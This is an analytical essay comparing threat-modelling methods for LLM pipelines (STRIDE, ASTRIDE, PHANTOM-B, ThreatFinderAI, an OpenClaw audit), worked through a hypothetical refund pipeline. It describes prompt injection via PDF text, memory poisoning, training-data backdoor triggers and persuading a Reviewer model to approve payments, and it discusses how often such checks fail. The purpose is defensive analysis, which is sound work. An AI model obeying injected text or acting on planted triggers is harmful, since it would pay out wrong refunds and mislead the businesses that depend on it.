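Variable behaviour doesn't by itself make a list of threats incomplete, because a threat is something that could happen. The Extractor may misread a receipt in one run and read it correctly in the next, but "the claim record may be false" is a threat in both. Data flow diagrams have always included customers and employees, whose behaviour also varies.

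Variable behaviour matters more when the team tests its defences. Code that rejects a badly formatted record will reject it every time, but a Reviewer that catches an attack in 95% of runs has about a 36% chance of catching it 20 times in a row (0.95<sup>20</sup>), so 20 successful tests would not show that it is reliable. Microsoft concludes that teams should focus on limiting the damage when a model misbehaves rather than expect to remove the risk completely.

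Bishop Fox instead attributes the problem to the assumption that each part of a system has a fixed role. This objection is strongest when a model is the orchestrator and weaker for the refund pipeline, where each stage has one task. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, adds that Shostack's four questions apply to any kind of software. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether STRIDE is a good enough way to answer "What can go wrong?"

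### Errors without an attacker

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studies false statements that a model makes up and later stages build on. In its example, the first stage of a financial pipeline gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second stage uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% annual increase. Even if the calculation is correct, the result is wrong, and it no longer looks like the original mistake.

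When GPT-4o checked for such errors, it detected 72.0% at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth. The paper estimates that the probability of an error escaping at each boundary between stages rises from 24.6% to 89.3%. It therefore recommends stopping errors from spreading instead of relying on later detection. Newer models would probably detect more, and errors don't always grow. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) points out that later agents may soften, correct or replace a false claim as well as repeat or amplify it.

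STRIDE's definitions, including the 1999 memo's definition of a threat, leave room for accidents. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data and resources changing only "in appropriate ways by appropriate people", which doesn't mention an attacker. An analyst could therefore record a misread receipt as tampering with the Extractor, but few would think to, because "tampering" suggests that somebody interfered.

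*TRACE* criticises STRIDE for covering whether someone may perform an action but not what harm a permitted person could cause. Its more practical answer is to keep STRIDE for finding threats and add a list of invariants, which are properties that must always remain true. For the refund pipeline, one invariant would be that total refunds for an order never exceed the amount paid. A £400 refund for a £40 lamp violates this whether a customer planted the figure, the Extractor misread it or an employee mistyped it, and the Payer's check against the sales records stops the refund in all three cases.

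That invariant would not protect an honest customer who loses a refund because the Assessor invented a returns rule, since the shop pays nothing. The shop could add a second invariant that every rejection must cite the number of a rule in the company files. Ordinary code could then check that the rule exists, but not that the Assessor applied it correctly.

### Prompts or boxes

Defenders of STRIDE often say that its categories are prompts for thought, so it doesn't matter if a new threat fits none of them neatly. Microsoft has not always used them this way. According to the 2007 Microsoft post, its teams began by asking what the spoofing or tampering threat was to each part of a diagram. They found this too haphazard, and decided that the point was to identify threats and put each in the "appropriate bucket", which would help them choose a remedy. Shostack, by contrast, intends his own checklist,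 PHANTOM-B, to lead analysts from a general threat to specific examples, and accepts that they may find a threat that is hard to classify.

STRIDE can classify prompt injection as tampering, but an analyst using the categories to find threats will probably think of prompt injection only if they already know about it. Nagaraja and Bahsi included it in their healthcare study, but they had combined their STRIDE analysis with entries from ATLAS and OWASP. The resulting threats fell into three families: conventional attacks on the platform, attacks on the trained model, and manipulation through prompts or context. A team that hadn't read ATLAS or OWASP might have found only the conventional attacks.

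### The e-mail-to-report study

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tries three methods on a real system from a small company. The system processes customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them, so its input is much like that of the refund pipeline. Its diagram has 10 processes, three of which use language models, as well as 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The standard per-element table would produce at least 166 questions for this diagram.

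They chose the methods from a literature search that began with 337 papers and ended with eight:

- The **AI-as-a-Service framework** has STRIDE-based lists of threats to data, models, processes and their environment. It also includes known attacks on machine learning, so it isn't plain STRIDE.
- **ADMIn** concentrates on attacks against data sets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is a software tool that adds prompts and models to the diagram. It takes threats from ATLAS and from OWASP's AI Exchange.

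Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed four processes that they classed as AI-aided, although they counted only three processes with models. The four handle PDFs, e-mails, customer records and reports. The analysis also covered the flows into and out of these processes. The researchers then compared the threats with the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications.

| OWASP category (2025) | STRIDE-based framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
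|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not found | All four processes | All four processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | All four processes | Three outgoing flows | All four processes, three outgoing flows |
| Data and model poisoning | All four processes, incoming flows | All four processes, incoming flows | Incoming flows, three outgoing flows |
| Unbounded consumption | PDF and report processes | PDF and report processes | PDF and report processes |
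| Supply chain | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Improper output handling | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Excessive agency | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| System prompt leakage | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Misinformation | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The tenth category, weaknesses in searches by meaning, did not apply to this system.

Missing prompt injection is a serious failure when a system reads strangers' e-mails, but the result depends partly on how the researchers matched threats to categories. The STRIDE-based framework includes evasion attacks, which are very close to prompt injection: someone manipulates outside input to change a model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues left a cell empty whenever a match was unclear. They were more lenient with data poisoning, which the framework doesn't list explicitly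 either, because an analyst can treat it as tampering. The healthcare study also treated prompt injection as tampering.

None of the methods found improper output handling, the category closest to hand-offs. In this system, one process prepares customer records and another turns them into reports, so an error in the records could end up in a report. ThreatFinderAI came nearest by listing poisoning against outgoing flows, but this doesn't prompt the analyst to ask what the receiving process checks before it uses the data. The two methods not based on STRIDE also missed this category, so STRIDE can't be the only reason it was missed.

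Scoring the methods against OWASP's list also affects their scores. The list has no entry for missing logs, so a method gets no credit for finding repudiation threats. ThreatFinderAI also benefits from using OWASP material. The study also didn't test which of the threats an attacker could carry out.

Seven members of the company's development team read a summary of the results and rated the methods on seven dimensions, and ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all of them. The STRIDE-based framework scored higher than ADMIn for finding relevant threats and for finding threats the team would otherwise have missed, even though ADMIn had found prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn's focus on models was less relevant to a company that rents them, and that its descriptions were less detailed. All three methods scored lowest on threats that arise from how people use the system.

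When asked which threats were most valuable, the developers consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". That remark supports the critics' third premise at least as well as the empty cell in the table does, because the developer's team has a product that reads outsiders' e-mails. The developers also wanted checklists, a short training session and a link to their work-tracking system.

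The study involved only one system and one small team, whose members rated the methods without having used them. The methods also describe threats at different levels of detail, which makes them hard to compare. The study shows that a STRIDE-based method can miss prompt injection, but not how often analysts using STRIDE would miss it.

### The audit of agent runtimes

STRIDE did better as the starting point for the audit of OpenClaw by Zhang and colleagues. They examined the agent's runtime, the ordinary code that builds prompts, calls tools, saves memories and checks permissions. Their diagram had three main trust boundaries: where the user's input enters the agent, where the agent passes work to its tools, and where it contacts outside services. They asked three questions at each boundary:

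1. What data that an attacker can control crosses here?
2. What privileged operation follows?
3. Which component handles the step between them?

At the hand-off from the Extractor to the Assessor, for example, the data is the customer's wording in the claim record, and the privileged operation is reading company files to recommend a refund. The component between them is the code that puts the record into the Assessor's prompt. The last answer is especially useful because it identifies the code to inspect or change.

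Zhang and colleagues used four of the six STRIDE categories to sort the flaws.

| STRIDE category | Where the code goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Building prompts and saving memories | The name of a folder enters the agent's instructions |
| Tampering | Running tools and add-ons | Outside data changes a command |
| Elevation of privilege | Isolating tools from the computer | A tool runs without a sandbox |
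| Information disclosure | Sending requests and writing logs | A password appears in a log |
| Spoofing | Checking who is making a request | A caller gets in without logging in |

The audit excluded denial of service because overload usually appears only when a program runs, although it kept cases where the code visibly lacked a limit. It excluded repudiation because it did not examine the integrity of logs. Both choices suit an audit that only reads source code, but the refund team should keep both categories. Otherwise the team could overlook the claim that causes 1,601 model calls and the log it needs to investigate a wrong payment.

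OpenClaw had 602 published security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and Zhang and colleagues could recover suitable code for 446. The largest groups were 77 cases of authorisation bypass, 31 in which a program could reach files outside the permitted folder, and 30 in which outside data could alter a command. Security teams have dealt with such flaws for decades, but the flaws are more dangerous in an agent because it often has access to the user's files, passwords and command line.

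Only six (12%) of 50 sampled audit warnings about current code correctly identified the pattern the rule was meant to find. The rules also missed many flaws that depended on the developer's intentions. For example, a list of blocked addresses looks the same in code whether or not somebody forgot an entry. The rules found 37.5% of incomplete blocklists with one scanner and 50% with the other.

This is good evidence that STRIDE can organise a search for flaws in the code around a model, but weaker evidence that STRIDE alone is enough to find them, since Zhang and colleagues based their rules on earlier OpenClaw flaws. Their audit also excluded failures that depend on a model's judgement, such as a Reviewer believing a false story, so it doesn't contradict the e-mail study. A pipeline needs both kinds of analysis because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an attacker can exploit an agent's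 code even if the model refuses every dangerous request.

### ASTRIDE

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It includes prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe use of tools, and "reasoning subversion", or interference with how an agent reaches its conclusions. Asking about this category once for each model in the refund pipeline would increase the list from 80 questions to 83.

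| Attack under A | In the refund pipeline | Existing STRIDE entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in the PDF misleads the Extractor | Tampering |
| Context poisoning | A false lesson enters the Assessor's long-term memory | Tampering |
| Unsafe use of tools | Mostly irrelevant, since ordinary code makes the payment | Elevation of privilege |
| Reasoning subversion | A persuasive story leads the Reviewer to approve | Tampering, elevation of privilege |

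A well-informed analyst would find the same threats without the new category, but it reminds everyone else to consider prompt injection. That reminder could have helped the developers in the e-mail study, and the three extra questions add little work.

The main drawback of category A is that it doesn't match the logic of the other six. Each of those is the failure of a property, such as integrity, which suggests what kind of defence to look for. No single property corresponds to A, so an analyst who files a threat there still has to work out what has failed. The category also covers only attacks, so it wouldn't help anyone anticipate an accidental error such as a misread receipt.

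Bandara and colleagues also automate the analysis. Three vision models independently list the threats in a system diagram, and a fourth model, gpt-oss, combines their lists. The team generated about 1,200 synthetic examples to train the vision models. One model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram before training, and afterwards also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use.

They conclude that the system makes threat identification significantly more accurate, but their evaluation consists mainly of training measurements and sample diagrams, without rates of correct and missed threats. One model also showed signs of overfitting. The prompt they publish for gpt-oss contains the three lists but not the diagram. Like the Reviewer in the refund pipeline, gpt-oss therefore can't check the source for anything that all three earlier models missed.

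### PHANTOM-B

Shostack leaves STRIDE unchanged and adds PHANTOM-B's eight threats only for the parts that involve a language model. In the refund pipeline, those parts are the Extractor, the Assessor and the Reviewer, so PHANTOM-B adds 24 questions, for a total of 104. The table gives one answer to each prompt.

| PHANTOM-B threat | Example in the refund pipeline | Does STRIDE already prompt for it? |
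|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in the PDF misleads the Extractor | Yes, if the analyst knows about it |
| Hallucination | The Assessor invents a returns rule | Hardly |
| Anthropomorphization | The shop expects the Reviewer to feel responsible for mistakes | No |
| Non-explainability | The shop can't tell a customer the real reason for a rejection | Partly, under repudiation |
| Training issues | Planted training data makes a certain phrase trigger approval | Yes, under tampering |
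| Over-reliance | Staff stop checking claims because the Reviewer approved them | No |
| Missing security engineering | Any stage can write to any slot in the shared state | Yes |
| Biases | The Reviewer rejects more claims written in clumsy English | No |

PHANTOM-B adds more than ASTRIDE because several of its prompts concern harm that can occur without an attacker. The bias example would pass every check described so far. Nobody has interfered with the claim, the Reviewer is allowed to reject it, and the payment limit doesn't matter because the Payer sends nothing. The shop could test for this bias by submitting the same claims in fluent and clumsy English and comparing the rejection rates. Shostack warns that bias combined with over-reliance can also lead a company to break the law.

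Anthropomorphization means treating software as if it had human feelings or intentions. A pipeline's stage names can encourage this. A manager who hears that a "Reviewer" approved every payment may imagine a careful colleague checking each claim against the receipt. Microsoft lists overestimating a system's intelligence as a source of accidental harm.

Some threats on the list are largely outside the shop's control. It can't remove poisoned documents from a provider's training data, but it can consider the risk when choosing a model. Shostack cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect models of very different sizes. Shostack leaves defences out of PHANTOM-B because they change faster than the threats, so the shop has to look for defences elsewhere.

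Shostack also keeps PHANTOM-B short on purpose. Dandy, who works at his company, reports that clients lose interest in long catalogues when they keep finding threats they already know from STRIDE. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) describes how the company developed PHANTOM-B with cloud providers, banks and other clients. Shostack's comparison rates it easier to use than OWASP's list but less detailed. None of these accounts reports a trial of whether teams find more threats with PHANTOM-B, and the company sells threat modelling training.

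### What neither list asks about hand-offs

An analyst using either list examines each model separately and can easily miss an error that spreads between them. In the financial pipeline, checking the second stage for hallucination might reveal nothing, because that stage calculated an increase from the figure it received. Microsoft observes that failures in AI systems often occur where components join. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recommend that future methods show where flawed output can spread, who must check it, and where people might rely on it too much.

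A team can do much of this now by also asking, at each hand-off, who could notice if the result were false. The answers are not reassuring for the refund pipeline before the shop adds any of the safeguards described earlier.

| Result | Received by | Who could notice an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim record | Assessor | Nobody can check the amount, since the Assessor doesn't receive the receipt |
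| Recommendation | Reviewer | The Reviewer could notice poor reasoning, but not a wrong amount |
| Decision and payment details | Payer | Nobody, since the Payer carries out whatever the Reviewer approved |
| Reasons | Customer | The customer, after the e-mail has arrived |

Giving the Payer access to the sales records would change the third answer for the amount and the destination. The fourth answer would stay the same, so a customer could still be the first to notice Maria Lopez's address in an e-mail about a lamp.
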